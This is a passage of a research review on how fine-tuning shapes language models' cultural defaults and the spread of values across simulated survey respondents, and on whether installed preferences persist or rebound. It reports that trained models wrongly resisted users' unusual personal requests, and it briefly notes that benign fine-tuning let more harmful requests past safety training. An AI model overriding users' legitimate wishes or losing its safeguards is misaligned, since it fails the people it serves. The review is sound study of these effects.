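The results without a country also support this. The statement that hosts open gifts at once is false for Indonesia and true for America, so judging it properly requires knowing the country. Yet with no country named, Llama after mixed SFT correctly judged 80% of false norms and 80% of true ones, and naming the country added only 5 or 6 percentage points. The model must have relied on other clues, such as details of the situation or the way DeepSeek-V4-Pro worded the false norms. The conflict signal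 subtracts the separate effect of the norm, so the model probably also learned something about which norms fit which countries, but the behavioural gain overstates how much.

The trained models also resisted when they shouldn't have. In another test, a person in the scenario asked for something unusual, such as a host who wants a guest to keep their shoes on. Llama advised doing what the person asked in 75% of cases before training and 26% after mixed SFT. The rates for Gemma and Qwen fell just as sharply. Adding 4,491 examples of such requests to Llama's training raised its rate to 100% and lowered its resistance when the country was named by only about 3 points. These results are consistent with a model that had learned to reject any departure from the custom, whether it was a false claim or a personal wish.

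When models are given only the country, their scores are limited partly by missing knowledge and partly because the country doesn't indicate which of several customs the question is about. Asked how to spend a free weekend in Hungary, Gemma suggested thermal baths, museums and walks, which is reasonable but omits the documented custom of spending free time with family. In a sample of 60 partly correct answers, 36 had this fault. Adding the relevant value to the country raised the trained models' scores to between 84% and 92%. A value can hint at the answer, but in the untrained models it helped even when it shared no content words with the norm.

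The comparison was uneven because one general rule covers every false norm, while each custom is a separate fact, and the test covered customs that were not in the training data. A fair comparison would require researchers to teach the model the missing customs and then test it on them in new situations. The results do support the narrower claim that a few thousand examples can greatly change how a model treats information in the prompt without adding much knowledge about particular countries.

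It is unclear how far that claim generalizes. All the norms come from one source, which treats each country as a single culture, and all the prompts are in English. The models have 8 to 27 billion parameters, and the largest resisted false norms best before training, so even larger models may behave differently.

### The few other comparisons

Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, compared neurons before and after fine-tuning on World Values Survey answers from 14 countries. They tested six models with 4 to 9 billion parameters. For each survey question, they listed the 100 most active MLP neurons in every layer, and they combined these into one list per model. In most cases, less than 10% of the neurons on a model's combined list before fine-tuning were still on it afterwards. The combined lists also became shorter, which suggests the fine-tuned models use fewer distinct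 neurons across the questions.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that pretraining leaves only a narrow part of the activation space free for new training, so fine-tuning represents many cultures within it. Their evidence doesn't establish this, and they acknowledge that it isn't a rigorous causal test. A small change in activation can move a neuron out of the top 100, and the most active neurons don't necessarily determine the answer. Removing American and Australian respondents from the training data made little difference to the overlap, so the change may be a general effect of fine-tuning. Training the same models on an unrelated subject would show how much of the change is specific to culture.

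*Localized, unstable, and entangled* (Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) shows why that control matters. It studies a related bias, models' tendency to write more positively about "us" than about "them", and finds that the internal connections behind this bias reorganise under fine-tuning. The study included training on Shakespeare as an unrelated control.

The other comparison covers 13 Arab countries. In *Cross-Cultural Transfer of Commonsense Reasoning in LLMs*, Almheiri, Hossam and colleagues (2025) trained models on 12 examples from one country at a time, using a variant of DPO that treats the examples as the preferred answers. They report that a linear probe could tell specific cultures apart more easily after training. That could mean the model represents the countries more distinctly, although its answers may not depend on the difference.

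The behavioural results suggest that much of the improvement had little to do with culture. Gemma 2 9B's average multiple-choice score rose by 23 points from 35%, which is about what guessing would give on questions with three options. When the researchers instead scored the probability of the correct continuation, its accuracy rose by less than 1 point. Examples from Indonesia or the United States could work as well as Arab ones on the multiple-choice questions. Twelve examples probably taught the model how to answer multiple-choice questions, and a change in its activations could reflect that rather than cultural learning.

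## Does fine-tuning teach a population's values or one typical answer?

CultureLens counts one documented custom per country as correct. That works for questions about wrapped presents, but people within a country disagree on many questions about values. If 60% of a country's respondents choose one answer, a model that gives this answer for everyone is right 60% of the time but doesn't represent the other 40%. A better accuracy score can therefore mean that the model has learned a country's most common answer but nothing about how its people differ.

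### Measuring the spread

Dispersion retention compares how much the simulated and the real answers vary:

dispersion retention = standard deviation of the model's simulated answers / standard deviation of the real respondents' answers

It is 1 when the two spreads match, 0 when every simulated respondent gives the same answer, and above 1 when the model's answers vary more than people's. Suppose five people rate on a scale from 1 to 10 whether divorce is justifiable. Three answer 1 and two answer 5, a standard deviation of 1.96. Three invented models simulate these five people, in the same order:

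| Model | Simulated answers | Accuracy | Dispersion retention | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone the commonest answer | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 60% | 0 | 1.6 |
| Understates the disagreement | 1, 1, 1, 3, 3 | 60% | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Has the right mix but the wrong people | 5, 5, 1, 1, 1 | 20% | 1 | 0 |

The last column is the Wasserstein-1 distance, which is the average gap between paired answers after both sets are sorted from lowest to highest. The third model matches the group's distribution of answers exactly but gets four of its five members wrong. High retention therefore isn't a sign of accuracy, and researchers need to report both measures.

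### From a base model to an assistant

*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) measured both at successive stages of training. Each prompt used about 60 words to describe a real World Values Survey respondent from one of 12 countries. It gave the person's age, sex, country, religion, trust in others and position on the two axes of the Inglehart–Welzel map. The model then answered a survey question as that person. The test had 10,000 respondent–question pairs.

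One series of models starts with the base version of Llama 3.1 70B and continues through the stages of Tulu 3, an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI built on it. The last row adds fine-tuning on WVS answers:

| Model | Accuracy | Distance | Retention, all countries | Five Western countries | Seven other countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50.3% | 0.52 | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.22 |
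| After SFT | 51.2% | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| After DPO | 49.7% | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| After reinforcement learning | 50.6% | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| DPO version, fine-tuned on WVS | 57.9% | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.33 |

General-purpose SFT halved the spread and improved accuracy by less than 1 point. The gap between Western and other countries also appeared at this stage, and the later stages changed little. In Bhatia and colleagues' experiments, SFT was also the stage that set models' political stances.

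The base model's answers varied more than people's, so some of the variation that SFT removed was noise. The base model also received a plain text prompt, while the others received a chat prompt. But its answers were the closest to people's of all 16 models in the study, so their variation can't have been only noise.

### What survey training added

For the last row, Ziaei trained the DPO version of Tulu 3 further, again with DPO, on 100,000 answers to 15 other WVS questions. The chosen answer was the respondent's own, and the rejected answer was a different one from another respondent. This training raised accuracy by 8.2 points and lowered retention from 0.64 to 0.50. The distance also fell, so the simulated populations moved closer to the real ones even though their answers became less spread out.

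Two simple rules provide baselines for the 57.9%. Giving everyone the most common answer to each question scores 52.6%, and giving everyone the most common answer in their country scores 63.2%. Ziaei worked out the most common answers from the test data, which raises both scores a little. Even so, the country rule scored higher than every model that was given a description of each person.

The loss of spread differed greatly between countries:

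| Country | Accuracy | Retention | Retention of an ideal average-guesser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great Britain | 53.5% | 0.87 | 0.35 |
| Australia | 57.5% | 0.79 | 0.35 |
| United States | 53.1% | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| Netherlands | 58.9% | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| China | 53.9% | 0.60 | 0.26 |
| Indonesia | 68.2% | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Kenya | 51.7% | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Ethiopia | 66.5% | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| Nigeria | 60.9% | 0.11 | 0.31 |

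The last column accounts for disagreement among people with the same description. Ziaei grouped real respondents by description and calculated how much the groups' average answers vary. A model that gave each person their group's average answer would have a retention of only 0.31 across the 12 countries. In Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya, the tested model's retention is below the country's value in this column, so Ziaei concludes that the model fails to reproduce differences that the descriptions do support.

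However, a model is most accurate when it gives each group's most common answer, not its average answer. If devout and secular Nigerians differ on average but 1 is the most common answer in both groups, the most accurate model answers 1 for all of them, so its answers have no spread. The Western figures are about twice what the descriptions justify, so the model may exaggerate the differences between groups of Westerners.

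These results come from only six test questions. Nearly everyone agrees on the importance of family, so losing the spread of answers does little harm there. When asked whether a man is ever justified in beating his wife, the fine-tuned model answered "never" for all 1,544 simulated respondents. That was right 79% of the time, but the average Kenyan answer was 3.44 on the ten-point scale. GPT-4o also answered "never" for everyone, without fine-tuning on survey data. The WVS didn't ask this question in Great Britain, so the British figure averages only five questions. Counting the missing question as zero would lower that figure from 0.87 to about 0.73.

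The description already includes the respondent's position on the Inglehart–Welzel map, and two more of the six questions, on homosexuality and on women as political leaders, help determine that position. Without them, the fine-tuned model's retention was 0.43.

### Why the answers bunch together

Ziaei's main tests always took the model's most likely answer, which hides minority answers even if the model gives them a fair probability. At a temperature setting of 0, a model always gives its most likely answer, while at 1 it draws answers in proportion to their probabilities. A model that puts 60% on one answer and 40% on another would therefore give the second about 40% of the time at 1. But raising the temperature to 1 in the fine-tuned Tulu model changed only 3.7% of answers and moved retention from 0.50 to 0.51, so the model had put almost all its probability on one answer per person.

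The ideal solution under cross-entropy, the usual loss in SFT, gives each answer the probability with which people choose it, so it preserves disagreement. Ziaei's explanation is that a model trained with cross-entropy converges on the average answer when the description doesn't determine the answer, but that is true of squared error, not cross-entropy.

DPO explains the bunching better. Suppose 60% of people with some description answer 1 and 40% answer 5, so that 1 is the chosen answer in 60% of the training pairs. At the penalty setting in these runs, the ideal DPO solution multiplies the starting odds by

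(0.6 / 0.4)^20 ≈ 3,300

The majority answer's probability would rise from 50% to 99.97%. A single pass through the data won't get that far, but it pushes in that direction. Similarly, a weak penalty turned slight preferences into default collapse in Dierking and colleagues' one-sided training. SFT on the same survey data lowered a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model's retention only from 0.73 to 0.68, compared with 0.62 after DPO.

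Reinforcement learning can fail for a similar reason. In one run, Ziaei rewarded each answer according to how common it was among real respondents in that country. Always giving the most common answer gets the highest reward under this rule, and retention fell to 0.21.

Safety training does not generally explain why language models' answers vary less than people's. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) reports that removing it increased the variety of answers in one model and reduced it in another. In the same study, a random forest, a conventional statistical predictor, lost about as much variety as the language models. Any method that makes a best guess about each person will tend to understate how much people differ.

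Training on survey data can also widen the spread of a model's answers. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), fine-tuning raised the average variance of simulated answers from 0.06 to 0.09, close to the 0.10 among real respondents. But the differences between simulated and real answers were still statistically significant for almost all of the 22 questions. For example, 85% of simulated respondents said they walked "a few times a week", compared with 16% of real ones.

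### The same answer for different countries

Dispersion retention concerns differences within a country. Zhang and colleagues, who compared neurons before and after training, also measured differences between countries. They had the same six models answer 31 WVS questions as 80 respondents from each of the 14 countries. For each pair of respondents from different countries, they calculated

difference = 100 × (1 − similarity of the two answers)

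Identical answers have a similarity of 1. On an ordered scale, the similarity falls evenly to 0 at opposite ends. They then trained each model on the answers of 20 other respondents per country, and trained a second copy without the Americans and Australians. The ranges below cover all six models and both kinds of training:

| Measure | Before training | After training | Real respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
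| Average difference between countries | 17.5–31.2 | 0.5–10.6 | 37.9 |
| Share of answers that match people's commonest answer | 39–42% | 46–58% | 50% |
| Number of options used per question | 2.1–2.7 | 1.1–1.7 | 3.6 |

The models' agreement with the people they simulated rose by 1.7 to 11.9 points, but the models' answers became far less dependent on the country. This happened even when the Americans and Australians were left out, so those respondents were not the cause.

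The models didn't always choose the majority's answer. When asked about trust in people of another nationality, 54% of respondents chose "trust somewhat", but nearly all the fine-tuned models chose "do not trust very much" for every respondent. Zhang and colleagues see this as a cautious middle position that stays close to most opinions. By their scoring, though, "trust somewhat" would have been closer on average.

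They also warn that training worsens the models' match with the Nigerian group, which was already the poorest. All six models got worse on this group when the training data had no Americans or Australians, but three of the six improved when trained on the full data.

A larger uncertainty is whether the probabilities behind the answers still depend on the country. Zhang and colleagues found that the answers became uniform, but they always took the most likely answer and did not test other temperatures. If a model gave an answer a 55% probability for Russians and a 90% probability for New Zealanders, this method would record the same answer for both.

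### Surveys and descriptions of behaviour

Survey data may also be a poor way to teach what distinguishes a culture. Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Surveys to Narratives*, trained a separate LoRA adapter for each of ten cultures, using WVS answers, Wikipedia articles, short scenarios from the etiquette test NormAd, or a mixture. They then tested every adapter on every culture's texts, where the task was to recognise offensive language. If training had taught cultural differences, the Korean adapter should do best on Korean texts. Their distinctiveness score, C-DIST, is

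C-DIST = average over cultures of (own adapter's score / best score of any adapter on that culture's texts)

If the Korean adapter scores 36 on Korean texts and the Greek adapter scores 40, Korean contributes 0.9 to the average.

| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WVS | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| WVS and Wikipedia | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| WVS and NormAd | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
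| All three | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.86 |

Adilazuarda and colleagues conclude that survey data alone blurs cultures together and that narratives make them more distinct. Only combining the survey data with NormAd raised the score in all three models. Adding Wikipedia to the survey data lowered the score in two models, and using all three sources gave the lowest or joint lowest score in every model.

The score is also flawed because ten identical adapters would get a perfect 1, with each tying for best on its own culture. Qwen's high values could therefore mean that its adapters barely differ. The full grid of results for Llama is better evidence of blurring, because after training on WVS data alone, the adapters showed no general tendency to do best on their own cultures.

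Training on survey data also lowered Llama's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 45.4 to 42.8, and adding NormAd's scenarios raised it to 50.4. These changes may have little to do with knowledge, since the models wrote their answers freely. Training on NormAd alone cut the score to 19.6, probably because the model followed instructions less well. Adding scenarios looks promising, but the evidence comes mainly from one of the three models. It improved Llama's score on the offensiveness task from 29.6 to 40.9 and hardly changed the other two models' scores.

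### Proposed remedies

Ziaei's remedy, prior mixing, sends a random 5% of the questions to a Qwen model with no survey training. On held-out test data, this raised retention from 0.51 to 0.62 and lowered accuracy by 1.3 points. Retention for Nigeria rose from 0.13 to 0.36, but a second model can add variety without adding information about Nigerians. In a trial, an even mixture of the two models raised retention to 0.98 but lowered accuracy to 46%.

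A more direct approach is to train on the whole distribution of answers. In *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave models a question and a country, and trained them to assign each answer letter a probability equal to the share of people who chose that option. If 40% of a country chooses a minority answer, the model scores best in training by giving that answer a probability of 40%.

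On new countries and questions, fine-tuning raised the similarity between the answer probabilities of Llama 3 8B's assistant version and the shares of people who chose each answer from 0.61 to 0.82, where 1 is a perfect match. The trained model still scored 0.79 with a randomly chosen country in the prompt, so most of the gain came from learning how people in general divide on a question. All the models' answers still varied less between countries than people's answers do.

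Other researchers use different model weights for different groups. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *CuMA* that a single set of weights has to compromise when training on different groups pushes it in opposite directions. Their system has eight LoRA adapters, and in each layer a router chooses two of them based on the current activations and a description of the user, such as "a 55-year-old Buddhist resident of Thailand". With Llama 3.1 8B, the system predicted 50.5% of WVS answers correctly, compared with 45.3% after ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights. Removing the user description from the router's input lowered accuracy by 3.6 points in a Qwen model.

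CuMA addresses a different problem from low dispersion retention. Sun and colleagues worry that a shared model hedges between groups, so they count it as a success that their system puts more of its probability on one answer for each kind of user. The system's probabilities were also closer to the human distribution overall, but Sun and colleagues don't report how much disagreement it preserves within a group. Its router also needs a description of the user, so the method doesn't settle which default to use when someone asks about a wrapped present and says nothing about themselves.

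Researchers can also leave the model unchanged and correct its results with a small sample of real people's answers. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) cites a comparison that found that prompting, fine-tuning and such corrections complement one another.

### When a typical answer is enough

Some uses don't need the full range of opinion. If a guest asks what hosts in Jakarta usually do with a present, the model should describe the usual custom, not that of a randomly chosen Indonesian household. Where customs vary, the model can explain that in a single answer.

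Results from *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark of how well models simulate people, support this distinction. Instruction tuning improved the simulation score by up to 40 points on questions where people largely agree. The benefit shrank as disagreement grew and disappeared on the most divisive questions. Giving one typical answer is most harmful when someone uses a model in place of a survey, or when a Nigerian user asks it what Nigerians think about a question that divides them.

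### A new default or a stereotype on top of the old one?

Ziaei, and separately Zhang and colleagues, named a country in every prompt, so their results can't show what happened to the default. They do show a possible drawback of changing it. Zhang and colleagues' models stopped varying their answers between countries, which moved them closer to the second run of the invented example, where the country term was gone.

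Mixing in another model's answers can't reveal what the first model's weights still contain, so the limited success of prior mixing doesn't support Ziaei's inference that the loss lies deep in the model's representations. The temperature test is more informative because it shows that training changed the probabilities and not just the final choice. But probabilities close to 100% can hide differences that remain in the log-odds. Suppose one description gives log-odds of −1 for an answer and another gives +1, which means probabilities of 27% and 73%. If training adds 8 to both, they become 7 and 9, which are still 2 apart, but the model now gives the answer more than 99.9% of the time in both cases. Ziaei did not measure the logits, which would have shown whether this had happened.

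An experiment on GPT-4o shows that a model can give the same answer for everyone even when it has information about how people's answers differ. Asked to answer as each person, GPT-4o gave "never" every time to the question about wife-beating. When Ziaei instead asked it for the probability of each answer and sampled from those probabilities, retention on that question rose from 0 to 1.02. But the method also produced far too much variety on the importance of family (retention of 2.02) and lowered overall accuracy from 51% to 40%, so part of the recovered spread may come from a general tendency to spread out probabilities. Ziaei did not try the method on the fine-tuned models, where it could help show whether survey training had erased the disagreement or only hidden it.

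## Does the old default return after further training?

Suppose a developer trains a model to tell hosts to put wrapped presents aside, and a customer then fine-tunes it to answer insurance questions, using data that never mentions presents. If the model goes back to telling hosts to open presents right away, the first training didn't persist, even if it seemed to work well.

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives a theoretical reason to expect the old default to return. It argues that language models are elastic, meaning that fine-tuning stretches a model away from what it learned in pretraining and further fine-tuning lets it spring back.

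### Training as compression

The theory rests on a link between prediction and compression. If a program knows how likely each next token is, it can give likely tokens short codes and unlikely ones long codes. With the best possible code, a text takes up about

length in bits = sum over tokens of −log2(probability the model gives to that token)

A token that the model gives a probability of 1/2 takes 1 bit to encode, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 takes 10. Pretraining and SFT both minimise the total number of bits needed to encode the training data, so training a model on several datasets amounts to compressing them together. The model has a limited number of weights, and using them for the largest dataset saves the most bits.

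Ji and colleagues consider a huge pretraining dataset, a much smaller alignment dataset and an even smaller dataset for later fine-tuning. They derive that when the last one grows slightly, the model's compression of each of the other two changes in inverse proportion to its size. They compare this to two springs joined end to end:

force ∝ size of the dataset × change in the model's distance from that dataset

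On this account, later fine-tuning disturbs what a model learned in alignment much more than what it learned in pretraining, because alignment uses far less text. The disturbance is measured by KL divergence. Post-training supplied so little of OLMo-2-32B-Instruct's training text that later fine-tuning would disturb its post-training thousands of times as much as its pretraining.

The experiments are better evidence than the proof because the proof treats the model as if it learned all three datasets at once, whereas real training is sequential. The definitions are also inconsistent, since an increase in the tracked quantity means better compression according to the formula but worse compression according to the text.

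### Resistance and rebound

The theory predicts resistance and rebound. Resistance means that a pretrained model tends to keep its original behaviour. Rebound means that the more alignment has changed a model, the faster it reverts when trained in the opposite direction.

To test resistance, Ji and colleagues split an SFT dataset into three parts, saved the model after training on each part, and collected answers from each saved version. They then trained the versions on one another's answers. Training a later version on an earlier one's answers gave a lower loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, which covered three Llama models and three datasets. With Llama2-7B and general instructions, for example, the loss was 0.167 when the third version trained on the first version's answers and 0.235 when the first trained on the third's. Some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721.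 The two directions also used different texts, so the earlier versions' answers may have been easier to predict.

In the rebound experiment, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 or 10,000 positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. They had each model continue reviews from the first few tokens and used a classifier to measure the share of continuations that were positive. The models trained on the most positive reviews started with the highest share, which fell fastest and then levelled off. These models also ended up with a lower share than the others, which their higher start can't explain.

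The initial drop was faster in larger Qwen models (0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters) and in versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining. Ji and colleagues found the same pattern with DPO, and when they trained on negative reviews first and positive ones second. The last result could mean that further training pulls the model back towards a fairly neutral pretrained state, or that one-sided training is generally easy to reverse, whatever the model learned in pretraining.

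These experiments covered sentiment and safety, not culture, and the second dataset always trained the opposite behavior from the first. So they don't show that later training on insurance would undo training on presents.

For culture, the theory's prediction also depends on where the default came from. Ryan and colleagues found that post-training moved models towards American opinions. If the Anglophone default comes mostly from post-training, a model that reverts towards its pretrained behaviour should become less American. The theory predicts a return of "open it now" only if the base model already had that default.

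### Is the pull really towards pretraining?

Some later evidence comes from ordinary fine-tuning data. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two assistants on 3,000 harmless instructions, chosen in three ways from a set of 15,000. They ranked the instructions by gradient size, which is how strongly an example pulls on the model's weights. They then measured the KL divergence from the base model and the share of harmful requests that got past the assistant's safety training:

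| Training examples | Llama: distance from base model | Llama: harmful requests that succeed | Qwen: distance from base model | Qwen: harmful requests that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original assistant) | not given | 3.2% | not given | 2.1% |
| Medium gradients | 0.68 | 4.9% | 0.18 | 5.8% |
| Random | 0.55 | 9.8% | 0.15 | 12.7% |
| Largest gradients | 0.51 | 15.1% | 0.14 | 18.4% |

The examples that weakened safety most also left the models closest to their base versions, as elasticity would predict. But without the original assistants' distances from the base models, the comparison can't show whether fine-tuning moved them closer. The examples with large gradients were mostly tasks with short answers, where the assistant would normally write more, so part of the shift may be in the length and format of answers.

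Bach and colleagues also checked whether these examples pushed the weights back toward their values before alignment. They found a modest effect in the last layer (correlations of 0.18 to 0.41) and none in the middle layers. If a cultural default depends on the middle layers, as the CultureLens results suggest, this effect might not restore it.

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, explain rebound without referring to pretraining. They derive how one step of SFT changes P, the probability that the model gives a wanted answer:

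change in P ∝ P × (1 − P) × (rebound + drive)

The drive depends on the training data. In the simplest version of the theory, the rebound is

rebound = −P × (concentration of wanted answers) + (1 − P) × (concentration of unwanted answers)

Concentration is the sum of the squared probabilities of the possible next tokens within each kind of answer. It is 1 if all answers of that kind continue with the same token, and 0.25 if they are evenly spread over four. Suppose a model puts presents aside 90% of the time and both concentrations are 1. The rebound is −0.9 + 0.1 = −0.8. If the "put it aside" answers are instead spread evenly over four tokens, the rebound shrinks to −0.225 + 0.1 = −0.125. A developer could therefore make a new default more durable by training on varied answers. Huang and colleagues report safety experiments that fit this prediction.

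This rebound pushes a strongly misaligned model towards alignment, as well as the reverse. By the same equations, rebound and drive cancel exactly when the training answers have the same probabilities as the model's own. Rebound therefore doesn't bring back an old default by itself; the new data must also differ from the model's current behaviour.

The theory also predicts that a model relearns a behaviour weakened by other training faster than it first learned it. Huang and colleagues observed this in experiments on safety, sentiment and emergent misalignment (broad bad behaviour that follows narrow fine-tuning). An Anglophone default might therefore come back quickly, but so might a new custom that the model had lost.

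Such quick relearning would make sense if fine-tuning changes a model's outputs long before it changes its representations. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, using small models and an artificial grammar. In one setting, each symbol had six possible expansions. After pretraining on the whole grammar, the models trained on text that used only three of the six.

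The deleted expansions had made up about half of the models' output, but the models soon produced almost none of them. When a deleted expansion appeared in a prompt, though, the models still treated it as equivalent to the remaining ones and used it to predict what came next. They lost this ability only after orders of magnitude more training. A cultural analogy would be a model that never advises anyone to open a present at once but can still correctly interpret a story in which the host does.

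Luo and colleagues attribute the slow loss to random drift in the weights. Halving the learning rate, the size of each training step, doubles the time to suppress the old output but quadruples the time to lose the representation. A model trained on two languages and then fine-tuned on one showed a similar separation between suppressing the output and losing the representation. A surviving representation allows an old default to return but doesn't cause it to.

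### Training on known mixtures of opinion

Real fine-tuning data often contain several groups' views in unequal proportions. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, controlled these proportions and tracked the models' preferences through several stages of training. They used American survey questions on which the majorities of two groups gave different answers. The pairs of groups were Democrats and Republicans, people with more and less education, and evangelical Protestants and everyone else. For each pair, they built eleven datasets, in which the share of examples where the first group's answer counted as correct ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points.

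They trained the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-2-7B. Every path began with SFT, because the untrained models chose the first option on about 95% or more of the questions. Some paths continued with DPO, with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), or with both in either order. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to each prompt, here eight, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. The measure was

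agreement = answers matching group 1 / (answers matching group 1 + answers matching group 2)

Amplification is the number of points by which a model's agreement goes beyond the mixture, away from 50%. A model that copied a 70% mixture exactly would have 70% agreement and zero amplification. The highest possible average amplification over the eight uneven mixtures from 10% to 90% is 25 points.

On reworded versions of the training questions, the models amplified the majority view in 44 of the 45 combinations of model, pair of groups and training path. One reason is that the researchers always took the model's most likely answer. When they used the full probabilities, amplification shrank, especially after SFT, but didn't disappear. Adding five general-knowledge questions for every opinion example reduced amplification only slightly. Having the models write out their reasoning first brought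 agreement close to the actual mixture.

Preferences shifted in the same direction, but less strongly, on questions that training had not covered. Mixtures beyond 30% or 70% had little further effect, and amplification was mostly negative.

A more serious problem is that the effect of the mixture mostly reversed when Liu and colleagues listed the answer options in reverse order. The models had evidently learned, at least in part, to choose particular option numbers rather than particular opinions. The results on removing preferences come from the same kind of question, so they may also partly reflect a tendency to choose particular numbers.

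### Removing an installed preference

To see whether later training could remove a preference, Liu and colleagues started from eleven SFT models with Democratic agreement between 0% and 99%. They varied the mixture only in the last stage and looked for one that brought agreement to 50%. The table shows this together with amplification, averaged over the three models and three pairs of groups from the published scores:

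| Training path | Average amplification | Starting models, out of 11, that no mixture could balance |
|---|---|---|
| SFT (twice in the removal test) | 15.4 points | 0 in every model family |
| SFT, then DPO | 16.5 points | at most 2 in each |
| SFT, then GRPO | 8.9 points | at most 2 in each |
| SFT, DPO, then GRPO | 4.4 points | 4 (Llama), 5 (Qwen), 8 (OLMo) |
| SFT, GRPO, then DPO | 12.9 points | 3 (Llama), 7 (Qwen), 0 (OLMo) |

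A second round of SFT on a mixture between 40% and 60% removed every preference, however strong it had been. DPO on a balanced mixture changed the model little, and it needed a clear majority of opposing answers to remove an extreme preference. If cultural defaults behave the same way, a developer who uses DPO after SFT could not expect a balanced set of answer pairs to produce a balanced model.

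GRPO can fail because it learns only from differences among the model's own answers. If a model gives the Democratic answer 99% of the time, all eight samples will be that answer 92% of the time (0.99^8), leaving almost nothing to compare. Liu and colleagues use this to explain why GRPO amplifies less after DPO, since DPO makes models very confident. It could also explain why DPO followed by GRPO preserved so many old preferences.

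The comparison between methods isn't entirely fair. SFT used a learning rate 40 times as high as DPO and GRPO did, and the resulting larger steps may partly explain why it removed preferences more effectively. The three-stage paths also trained the old preference twice before trying to remove it. The results are therefore more reliable as a description of these particular recipes than as a ranking of the methods.

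### What remains under a reversed preference

Two models can favour Democrats equally although one began with a Republican preference and the other did not. To find out whether that history matters, Liu and colleagues tried to flip the answers of 297 Llama models. In one test, they halved the change in weights from the last training stage. In another, they fine-tuned the model on 40 examples with the opposing group's answers, taken from other questions. The table shows the share of answers that flipped to the opposing group:

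| Preference after the first and last stages | Two stages: last update halved | Two stages: 40 opposing examples | Three stages: last update halved | Three stages: 40 opposing examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republican, Republican | 0% | 20% | 0% | 25% |
| Democratic, Democratic | 1% | 26% | 6% | 28% |
| Neutral, Republican | 11% | 36% | 9% | 44% |
| Neutral, Democratic | 13% | 29% | 8% | 41% |
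| Republican, Democratic | 59% | 37% | 57% | 83% |
| Democratic, Republican | 48% | 35% | 21% | 62% |

Halving the weight change from the second stage of training flipped 48% to 59% of answers in models where that stage had reversed the preference from the first, against 0% to 1% where both stages agreed. Much of this difference would appear if each stage simply added to or subtracted from the log-odds of an answer. In the invented gift model, fine-tuning lowered the log-odds of "open it now" from +2 to −1. Undoing half of that change gives +0.5, so the model prefers "open it now" again. If the second stage had instead raised the log-odds from +2 to +5, undoing half of the change would leave +3.5 and the same answer. The result suggests that the second stage often added a new preference without erasing the old one, although exposing the old one takes a deliberate edit to the weights.

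The 40 examples are a better guide to what ordinary fine-tuning might do. In three-stage models, they flipped 62% to 83% of answers when an earlier preference had been reversed, compared with 41% to 44% when the model began neutral. In two-stage models, they flipped 35% to 37% and 29% to 36% respectively, so an old preference made little difference.

The 40 examples flipped 48% to 63% of answers when DPO had reversed the preference, but only 21% to 24% when a second round of SFT had reversed it. A default that developers reverse with DPO may therefore be easier to bring back, although the difference in learning rates could also explain this result.

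Liu and colleagues also tried to flip answers without changing the weights by pressuring the model in the prompt or adding a steering vector. Llama models with a clear preference after the first stage were generally harder to flip than those that began neutral, even if later training had changed that preference. The steering result did not hold across all three model families.

### Preferences passed on through neutral tasks

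A model can also pick up an old preference from another model. In distillation, developers train a student model on a teacher model's answers. Liu and colleagues chose pairs of teachers with opposite preferences and had them answer 5,000 questions from each of three neutral sets: pronoun puzzles, general knowledge and school mathematics. They then trained three small models on these answers, without any opinion questions.

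Students of opposite teachers ended up with slightly different opinions. On questions that the teachers' opinion training had covered, the students' agreement scores differed by 1.5 to 5.6 points on average, compared with 63 points for the teachers. On the other questions, the students differed by 1.0 to 3.8 points and the teachers by 29. In the averaged results, the difference between students went in the same direction for every student, teacher path, pair of groups and set of neutral questions.

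Some of the transfer of preferences could come from the teachers' habits of choosing certain option numbers. On the pronoun puzzles, two paired teachers differed by as much as 65 points in how often they chose option 1. But preferences also passed through the mathematics answers, which the teachers wrote out freely, so these habits can't explain all of the transfer.

The source of the insurance company's training data might therefore matter as well as the subject. If a model with an Anglophone default wrote the insurance answers, they could pull the company's model slightly towards that default, even if they never mentioned a custom. It would look as if the default from pretraining had returned, although the new data had caused the shift.

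### The missing test on culture

These experiments tested preferences of American groups, which the researchers had installed shortly before trying to remove them. A default learned from trillions of tokens of pretraining text could be much harder to displace. Liu and colleagues repeated the mixture training on finished assistants, which gives a hint about inherited preferences. After SFT, the assistants' agreement scores differed by an average of only 2 points from those of models that had started as base models. The differences were larger after DPO and GRPO, especially with mostly Republican examples, perhaps because the assistants kept some of their earlier leanings.

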